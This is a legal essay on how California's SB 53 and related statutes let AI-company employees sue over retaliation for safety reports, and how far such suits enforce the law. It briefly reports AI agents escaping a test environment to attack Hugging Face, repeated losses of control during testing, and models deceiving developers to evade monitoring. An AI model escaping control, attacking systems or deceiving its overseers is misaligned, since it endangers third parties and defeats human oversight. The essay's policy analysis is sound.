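# Employee whistleblower lawsuits as private enforcement of frontier AI safety laws

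## What SB 53 requires and who may enforce it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, regulates the safety of the most powerful AI models. It was the first such law passed by an American state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's client note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law puts safety duties on the companies that build these models and protects some of their whistleblowers.

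Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the safety duties, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Employees cannot sue for the penalty, but if the company punishes certain employees for reporting a violation, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code lets them sue the company themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note, lists both kinds of lawsuit among the consequences an employer should expect if it fails to comply.

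Suppose a researcher finds that her employer released a model without the tests it had promised to run. SB 53 doesn't let her sue over the missing tests, but if the company fires her for reporting them to the Attorney General, she can sue over the firing. The tests would enter that case only as the subject of her report. To what extent can lawsuits like hers enforce a safety law?

### The safety duties

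In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the duties fall on "frontier developers": those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry most of the load. Each of them must:

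- write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one, and then follow that document;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in a report that accompanies each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it picks;
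- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a shorter transparency report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

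The definitions narrow the law's reach considerably. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

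In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state's position was that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Newsom for rejecting a stricter bill two years earlier.

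The framework duty is unusual because the company writes the rule it must then obey. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described how this can go wrong. Once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop it from deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive said had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards. OpenAI answered that they applied only when a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 gave the Midas Project no way to bring its accusation before a judge, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm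 nor deny that it was investigating.

### The Attorney General's position

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause. Even for a large developer, the maximum penalty of $1 million looks modest, since it is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for being "large". However, the Attorney General could seek that amount for each of several violations.

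Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its statute on public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers the community at large), but not SB 53's penalty clause.

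That is a little surprising, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. Part of the reason may be that SB 53's clause lets the Attorney General seek only money, while this complaint also asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

The complaint also shows how hard it can be to find out what happens inside one of these companies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the charge that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's inquiries. Bonta's lawyers allege that the company answered their subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. They also write that OpenAI admitted losing control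 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are true, a state law office with subpoena power spent months investigating a single company and still could not learn what had happened inside it.

SB 53 also leaves out the annual third-party audits that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that with no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Bonta seems to agree, since he and a state senator introduced a bill at the start of December 2026 to slow AI development and manage its risks better,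 according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

### Private enforcement

A legislature can let private people sue to enforce a public law, either in place of a government agency or alongside it. This is called private enforcement, and American statutes provide for it in a few ways.

SB 53 does not create citizen suits or qui tam suits for its safety duties. A citizen suit lets a member of the public ask a court to make a company obey the law. For example, someone who uses a river can sue a factory whose discharges into it break the federal Clean Water Act. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues in the government's name and keeps a share of any money the court awards. The defendant is usually a business that has cheated the government, for instance by billing it for work never done.

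SB 53 creates a retaliation claim. Retaliation is punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or a cut in pay. The employee sues over what the company did to her, and the parties argue in court about why the company did it. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reported, but she does not have to prove that the company broke its safety duties. Section 1107.1 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

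### Dangers that broke no law

California already barred retaliation against whistleblowers before SB 53. The older rule protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their information disclosed a violation of law. That standard works for reports of tax fraud or illegal dumping, but it works poorly for a new and mostly unregulated technology, where a practice can be very dangerous and still be legal.

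AI employees made this complaint publicly in 2024, after a dispute that began with severance papers. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI that April, after two years on its governance and safety teams, because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he stood to lose at about 85 percent of his family's net worth, which journalists estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million.

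Hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the agreements until Kokotajlo described his refusal in an online comment in May. Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI soon promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from it. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements. In July, whistleblowers from the company complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements were illegal. But OpenAI had backed down because of bad publicity, and its promises did not stop another AI company from drafting the same agreements.

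On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked for no new statute. Instead, they asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

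Two of the signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo, did turn to lawmakers that August. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they urged Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature to pass SB 1047, which also had a whistleblower clause. They argued that employees are the first to know when an AI developer does something seriously unsafe. They alleged, for example, that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its internal safety procedures. The older rule would probably not have protected an employee who reported that release to the state unless she could point to a statute that it broke, because she would otherwise have been reporting only a violation of company policy.

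Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to prepare a report on how California should govern advanced AI. Their working group finished it in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders get the means to check them, including whistleblower protection. It cited the open letter and described the same gap with almost the same example, in which a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may create a clear risk without breaking any existing law. It suggested that lawmakers might protect a broader range of whistleblower reports. It deliberately did not discuss how to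 enforce such protections or how they would interact with non-disclosure agreements, so it gave the Legislature no advice on who should be able to sue.

About three weeks later, Wiener expanded his pending bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. He drew the new provisions from the working group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

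The final text deals with the gap in two ways. It protects a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids the conduct behind it. It also makes a large developer's framework binding, so an employee can report a skipped safety step that the company had promised as a violation of state law. In 2024, skipping that step would have broken only an internal policy. This second protection is weaker when the framework contains few commitments, or words them as loosely as the ones OpenAI and the Midas Project argued over, because employees then have fewer violations to report and the Attorney General has fewer to punish.

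## Which employees and which reports are protected

To sue under SB 53, an employee must have made a protected disclosure, which is a report that her employer may not punish. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code defines it by who made the report, what it was about, who received it and what the reporter had reason to believe. If her report fails on any of these points, she has no claim under that section, even if the company fired her for making it. She may still have a claim under section 1102.5, the older whistleblower statute, which protects employees throughout California but only when they report something illegal.

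### Who may report

Section 1107.1 protects a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a narrow reading that covers only a developer's safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risk. It also describes a wider reading that includes everyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can be a critical safety incident. The Institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

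The wide reading depends on SB 53 having two definitions of "critical safety incident". In the Business and Professions Code, which contains the company's safety duties, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the Labor Code, which determines who is a covered employee, it also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. Many security engineers could say that their job is to prevent an expensive theft, but few could say that it is to prevent deaths. The Labor Code definition also applies to any foundation model, including one too small to be a "frontier" model. It does not treat a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

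The mismatch matters if, for example, thieves copy a model's weights and use them to cause $20 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The engineer who guards the weights is probably a covered employee. But the company has no duty to tell the state about the theft, so if she complains that it didn't report it, she is not reporting a violation of SB 53.

In a dispute over whether an employee is covered, the employee could cite the Legislature's direction that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The company could argue that the Legislature meant to exclude many people, because an earlier version of the bill protected every employee and the Legislature replaced it with a narrower one. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or with a written one each year that employees acknowledge. A company that has sent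 someone the yearly notice would find it awkward to argue later that she was never covered.

Her employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026, the Institute could identify only two from public information, xAI and OpenAI. That was probably an undercount, since Anthropic had already told the Legislature that the bill would govern developers like itself. The test depends on how much computing power a company has used in training, which an employee outside the training team may not know.

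### What the report must be about

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that comes from a catastrophic risk, even if it involves no violation of law.

A danger qualifies only if it meets several conditions at once. The possible harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the model must be doing something the statute lists, such as evading control. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the danger specific and substantial. A general worry that AI might end badly would presumably not qualify.

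The $1 billion alternative may protect fewer reports than it seems to. A model that could drain $2 billion from bank accounts without hurting anyone would pose a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition. But section 1107.1 protects reports of danger to "public health or safety", and a company could argue that theft endangers neither.

A covered employee can make a protected report before anyone is hurt. If she learns that her company released a model without the tests it promised in its framework, for example, she can report that the same day. The San Francisco Public Press, in a critical investigation of the law, reported that employees are protected only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. This seems to conflate two provisions. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines who is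 covered and what the company must report to the state, not what a covered employee may report.

### Whom she may tell and what she must believe

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, pointed out that the statute doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, or which attorney general it means. The doubt about Congress matters more because the U.S. Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

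An employee can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. State law requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing on the bill. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

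The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" what her information shows. She can be wrong, but she needs facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to believe the same thing. Section 1102.5 uses the same standard, which the Institute for Law & AI considers friendly to whistleblowers.

SB 53 applies a lower standard to the anonymous internal channel that every large frontier developer must provide. A covered employee may use the channel if she "believes in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, so an honest belief is enough. The Institute points out that an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1. This would happen if a researcher reported an honest suspicion on evidence too thin to give her reasonable cause, and the company worked out who she was and fired her. The Institute thinks companies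 will often be able to identify the author, particularly if only a small group has access to the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who gave free legal advice to Kokotajlo and others behind the 2024 open letter, would have preferred good faith as the general standard for protection. He said in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) that it would be a "much simpler standard for a techie" to rely on, since an engineer would not have to act as a lawyer or a risk analyst before speaking up. In its comments on state bills, the Institute for Law & AI cited two existing laws that protect good-faith reports, a federal statute covering hazardous conditions and an Illinois one covering danger to the public. California's working group had also mentioned good-faith reporting as a possible model.

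Lessig's change to the standard of belief would help researchers with thin evidence, who are probably the most common case in a field where evidence is often thin. It would do less about the other conditions. An engineer who expects a risk to stay below the threshold has no good-faith belief that it is catastrophic. The change also would not settle whether her job makes her a covered employee.

### The older statute

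Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, says it covers people "employed by an employer, private or public". Section 1107.1(j) expressly keeps this older statute available, including to employees who are not "covered employees" but want to report violations of SB 53.

| | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
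| Who may report | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to act | Any government or law enforcement agency, superior, or colleague with power to act; also testimony to a public body that is investigating |
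| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Trade secrets | No exception in the text | Does not protect revealing them |

SB 53 made a large developer's framework legally binding, so the older statute now protects any employee who reports that the company has broken it. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* emphasised that the law now protects all employees who report false statements about risk and other breaches, but only a subset of those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

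The Institute for Law & AI lists other breaches that any employee can report, including missing transparency reports and unreported safety incidents. The second is awkward to report because an employee needs reason to believe that her company failed to notify the state, and those notices are confidential. The Institute suggests that companies therefore have an incentive to tell their staff when they have filed a notice.

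Luskin was more sceptical of subdivision (j), which she read as an admission that many AI employees lack the rights SB 53 creates. That is true of the right to report a danger that breaks no law. But SB 53 and section 1102.5 overlap heavily in protecting reports of violations, and the Institute notes that section 1102.5 has its own rule shifting the burden of proof to the employer.

The treatment of trade secrets may be a bigger difference. Legalfina's *Section § 1101* summarises section 1102.5 as not protecting employees who reveal trade secrets, and many safety problems at an AI company are hard to describe without some confidential detail about how it trains or tests its models. Section 1107.1 contains no such exception. A court would have to decide whether a covered employee may therefore include trade secrets in her report, but on the face of the text she is in a better position than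 a colleague who relies on section 1102.5.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company's brochure says outside experts tested a model for catastrophic risks, and a sales employee sees internal emails showing that the tests never took place. She is almost certainly not a covered employee under SB 53. But the law forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and not only in official reports, so the brochure may well be illegal. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told her manager, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. She may have no anonymous way to report it inside the company, because SB 53 requires the internal channel only for covered employees.

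A contractor who red-teams models, attacking them to find their weaknesses, has less protection than the sales employee, although he knows far more, because both statutes protect only employees. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that, after late amendments, third parties such as red-teamers and auditors have no whistleblower protection under the bill. He could argue that he is an employee in substance, an argument the Institute for Law & AI thinks is possible for contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts. Greenberg Traurig, writing for employers, also pointed to California's broad definition of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, and suggested that AI developers check whether their contractors' practices comply.

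If the red-teamer is instead employed by a testing firm, section 1102.5 might protect him from retaliation by that firm, since it covers reports of "a violation of state or federal statute" without specifying that the violator must be his own employer. But the AI developer could still stop hiring the firm, and neither statute would give him a claim for that.

The Institute for Law & AI criticises the threshold because a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be bad enough to report, but an engineer who fears 40 deaths would still have a claim in many cases. The threshold counts serious injuries together with deaths, so an attack that killed 40 people and badly injured 15 would pass it. It also covers a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, even if she thinks a smaller harm is more likely. If she thinks a chemical attack would most likely kill 40 people but could well kill 200,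 she can reasonably report a risk of more than 50 deaths.

Section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who reports a danger too limited to count as a catastrophic risk. For example, she might fear that a model running a remote plant could escape control and kill all 40 workers there. Section 1102.5 would protect her report only if the company were breaking some law. Even a false public statement about the plant might not violate SB 53, because the act's ban concerns statements about catastrophic risk. She might still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that California judges developed without a statute. Luskin thinks this claim gives AI employees significant rights, but finds it unclear whether SB 53's promise to preserve other remedies covers it.

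Harm spread over many incidents is harder still. An AI agent could, without human direction, break into hospital computers over six months, with each intrusion delaying treatment and killing two or three patients. The total could exceed 50 deaths even though no single incident came near that number. The statute doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer could try to argue that the whole campaign was one. The employee's position improves after the first death, because a loss of control that kills even one person is a critical safety incident if a frontier model is involved. If the company fails to report it within 15 days, any employee can report that failure. Before the first death, an employee who foresees the pattern has no such violation to report.

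Other slow harms fall outside the act entirely. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing about whistleblower bills, gave the example of an employee who reveals that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. This harm would probably not count as a catastrophic risk however many people it affected, because the chatbot does none of the things on the statute's list.

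In the last case, a researcher on the safety team gives a journalist strong evidence of a catastrophic danger. She is a covered employee and her report has the right content, but a journalist is not a permitted recipient under either statute. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Section 1107.1 restricts confidentiality agreements only so far as they block reports to permitted recipients, so it does not affect an agreement not to talk to the press.

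The same is true if she tells an outside evaluator, including one the company hired to test the model, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor her superior or colleague. If she also sent the evidence to her manager or the Attorney General, those reports would be protected, but the company could claim that it fired her for talking to the outsider. The lawsuit would then depend on which report led to her firing.

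### How the bill became narrower

The first version of SB 53 was simpler and, as of April 2025, protected any employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee argued that government bodies mostly lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information, and that whistleblowers are often the "last line of defense" when commercial incentives work against public safety. That version also set a higher threshold for harm, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

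By July the bill was wider in some ways. That month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a ban on contracts that would stop outside organisations from reporting catastrophic risks they had found while assessing a developer's models. It also describes the amendment that lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. At that stage, the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the hospital example. The bill also treated assisting in a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, whereas the final act covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

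Most of the cuts came in September. The amended bill replaced "employee" with "covered employee", dropped the protections for outsiders, and removed "scheme, or course of conduct". It also required a "specific and substantial danger", when previously a catastrophic risk had been enough. The Public Press traced much of the rewriting of the whistleblower provisions to between 2 and 5 September. Wiener told the paper he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

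Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He said that if too many people had these protections, more people might use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors had tried to balance public safety against the companies' trade secrets.

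Critics think the bill strikes the wrong balance. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition was "concerning". The Public Press also noted that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect both contractors and employees, and cover hazards that break no law. Luskin argued that the high thresholds would discourage employees with reasonable concerns from coming forward and give companies many phrases to litigate.

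The worry that these conditions discourage reports seems right to me because of how they combine, even if courts read each one generously. Before she speaks, an employee has to decide whether her job is covered, whether the harm is large enough, whether it would happen in one incident and whether her evidence is good enough. She may be fairly confident about each but not about all of them together, and if she is wrong about one, she may lose her job without a remedy. Reasonable cause requires much less than proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, went too far when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower needs a "crystal ball" and must be able to prove how much damage would follow. Still, an employee who read the statute without a lawyer might easily get the same impression.

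There are also decent arguments for narrow protection. The Institute for Law & AI, though critical of the law overall, accepts that people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge these risks, so their reports will be better informed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any protection for reports of lawful dangers. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly committee's September analysis, they argued that existing law draws a clear line at illegality, whereas a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk.

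Neither expertise nor secrecy is a very convincing reason to limit who may report. The reasonable cause requirement already screens out uninformed employees. To protect secrecy, SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires the state to strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing them on. The Legislature could have extended the same safeguards to reports from accounting staff. The restriction on who may receive reports is the main protection for the company's information.

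The burden on companies is a better reason to limit protection to the safety team. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post, calls the law a potential "layoff shield". It argues that an employee facing dismissal could file a whistleblower claim and get a court to freeze the decision for months, because the standard for a temporary order is low. SB 53 lets a company dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to her claim, but the two sides may disagree about what is unrelated. If more employees can bring such claims, companies will face them more often in ordinary layoffs. That could justify a weaker or slower remedy for employees outside the safety team, but it is a poor reason to give them no protection at all when they report a danger that breaks no law, the kind of report the 2024 open letter was about.

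## How a retaliation lawsuit works, from complaint to remedy

An invented case illustrates the steps. A safety engineer at a large frontier developer finds that her company released a model without the biological-weapons tests it had promised in its framework. On 2 March she reports this to her manager and to the Attorney General. On 23 March the company fires her for "mishandling documents", citing internal files that she had in fact copied to her own laptop. Her job makes her a covered employee and her report meets the conditions for protection, so the case will depend on why the company fired her.

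She can go straight to a state trial court. The employment lawyer Kyle Smith (2026) explains in *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* that employees do not have to complain to an agency before suing under the older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 does not require this either.

Her lawyer would probably plead several claims together, because SB 53 lets her add its remedies to those of other laws. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) is an example of combining claims. xAI dismissed the firm's client, Devin Kim, in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the complaint does not rely on section 1107.1. It brings claims under section 1102.5, a companion provision (section 98.6), and the Unfair Competition Law, along with claims for the tort of wrongful discharge and for breach of the implied promise of good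 faith in his employment contract. The engineer could plead most of these claims and add section 1107.1.

### The employee's burden

Section 1107.1 divides the burden of proof between the two sides. The engineer must first show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. The jury must find this more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Legislature copied this rule almost word for word from section 1102.6, which sets the burdens of proof for the older statute, so courts will very probably interpret the two the same way.

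The leading case on section 1102.6 involved Wallen Lawson, who worked for the manufacturer PPG, looking after its paint in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets and whose evaluations had become poor.

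The federal trial judge applied the ordinary test for employment discrimination, from the 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. Under that test, the employee first offers basic evidence that she made a protected report, that her employer acted against her, and that the two are linked. The employer then states a legitimate reason for its action. Finally, the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext, or cover story. Lawson failed at the last step because he had too little evidence that PPG's complaints about his performance were a pretext.

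On appeal, the federal court asked the California Supreme Court which test applied. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022) wrote for a unanimous court that the contributing-factor test in section 1102.6 applied. Under the *McDonnell Douglas* test, courts assume that an employer had one true reason and try to find it. The contributing-factor test allows for several reasons, so an employee can carry her burden even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as retaliation was also one of its reasons. Kruger quoted a federal definition of a contributing factor as one that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision".

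PPG argued that judges should at least keep the old test for summary judgment, when they can end a case without a trial. Kruger answered that employees would then have to show that retaliation was in effect the only reason before they could try to prove that it was one of several. PPG also warned that more meritless claims would go to trial. She replied that employers can still use their own defence at summary judgment, and that complaints about the low threshold belonged with the Legislature. National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation* reports that Lawson's own case went back to the trial court to be decided under the new test.

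Under the ordinary test, the company would produce its document policy and a log of what the engineer copied, and she would have to prove that the files were not the real reason it fired her. That could be impossible, since companies do worry about confidential files on personal laptops. Under section 1107.1, she can concede that the worry was real and still meet her burden if her report also contributed to the firing.

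She would need evidence of that. Three weeks is a short interval, and Smith says timing is often the strongest evidence of retaliation. The company may have given her one reason in the meeting and a different one in writing, or been more lenient with colleagues who copied files. She might obtain a message in which her manager complains about the call to the Attorney General.

Her case is harder if a company lawyer, investigating her complaint in good faith, checks who has opened the test records and discovers the copying. Nobody would have looked without her report, so in a literal sense it helped to cause the dismissal. But Kruger accepted that an employee must still prove a retaliatory motive. If the people who fired her cared only about the files, the engineer should lose at this stage. She would have a better argument if the company did not normally check access logs and began to do so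 the day after she spoke up.

### The company's burden

If the engineer meets her burden, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons". Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. In California, clear and convincing evidence means that the point must be highly probable. This burden is heavier than hers, so an unclear record should favour her.

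The company's chance of success would depend on how it has handled other cases and on what she copied. It would have a good chance if it had fired six people in the past two years for taking similar files, none of whom had reported anything, and if her laptop contained unreleased training code unrelated to her complaint. If four colleagues had only been warned for doing the same thing, it would probably fail, even if its written policy allows dismissal for a first offence.

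The files might also be the evidence for her report, such as records showing that the tests never took place. If the company fired her for sending those records to the Attorney General, it could hardly call the dismissal "independent" of the report. Section 1107.1 also forbids any policy that prevents a covered employee from making such a disclosure. Under section 1102.5, the company could invoke the exception for trade secrets. If the engineer copied 4,000 files when 12 would have proved her point, a jury would have to decide whether the company would have fired someone for copying the other 3,988. Neither statute gives much guidance on how many files she may take.

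If the defence succeeds, it defeats the whole claim. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), deputy sheriff D'Andre Lampkin had stopped a retired colleague and reported that the man tried to use his connections in the department to avoid trouble. Lampkin alleged that the man's friends then arranged a suspension, a search of his home and the loss of his medical benefits. The jury found that Lampkin's report had contributed to the department's actions against him but that the department would have taken the same actions anyway, and it awarded him nothing.

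Lampkin might have won some relief under California's main employment discrimination statute. In *Harris* (2013), the state Supreme Court held that an employer that proves the same defence owes no damages, but that a judge may still order it to change its practices, declare that it discriminated, or make it pay the employee's legal fees. Courts have refused to extend that rule to whistleblowers. In *Ververka* (2024), another Court of Appeal panel held that the defence under section 1102.6 also rules out a declaration that the employer retaliated. Section 1107.1 uses nearly the same words as section 1102.6, so courts would probably treat the engineer's claim the same way.

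That is a serious risk for someone with a blemish on her record. As the *Harris* court recognised, an employee usually cannot tell at the outset whether the employer would have made the same decision without the bad motive. She learns what evidence the employer has only after she sues.

### Orders before trial

Lampkin filed his complaint in August 2017 and got his verdict in February 2023. An AI engineer who waited that long would return to a very different field, if she returned at all. A preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while the case goes on, could put her back on the payroll within weeks.

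Such an order is normally hard for a dismissed employee to get. A California judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Federal judges also require the plaintiff to show she will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair. Lost pay rarely qualifies, because the employer can pay it later with interest. Judges are also reluctant to make people work together against their will.

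Under section 1107.1(h), appropriate relief "shall be issued" when there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is easier to show than that the engineer will probably win. The judge must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, who may keep quiet after seeing what happened to her. This addresses the usual objection that money can make up for her losses later, because paying her lost salary in three years' time will not recover the warnings her colleagues decided not to give.

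The company could still argue that reasonable cause is necessary but does not oblige the judge to act, because the same subdivision lets a judge grant temporary relief that the judge considers "just and proper". It might cite *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a federal labour statute with almost the same wording. The justices held that the traditional test still applied, and rejected a looser one that asked whether the government had reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law. But lower courts had developed that looser test themselves, whereas California's Legislature wrote reasonable cause into its statute. The engineer therefore has the stronger argument, though a cautious judge might weigh the traditional factors anyway.

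An appeal would not suspend the order, because section 1107.1(i) makes an exception to California's usual rule. Normally, an appeal suspends an injunction that compels someone to change the existing situation, as an order to rehire an employee would. Without the exception, a company could appeal on the day it lost and refuse to rehire the engineer until the appeal ended.

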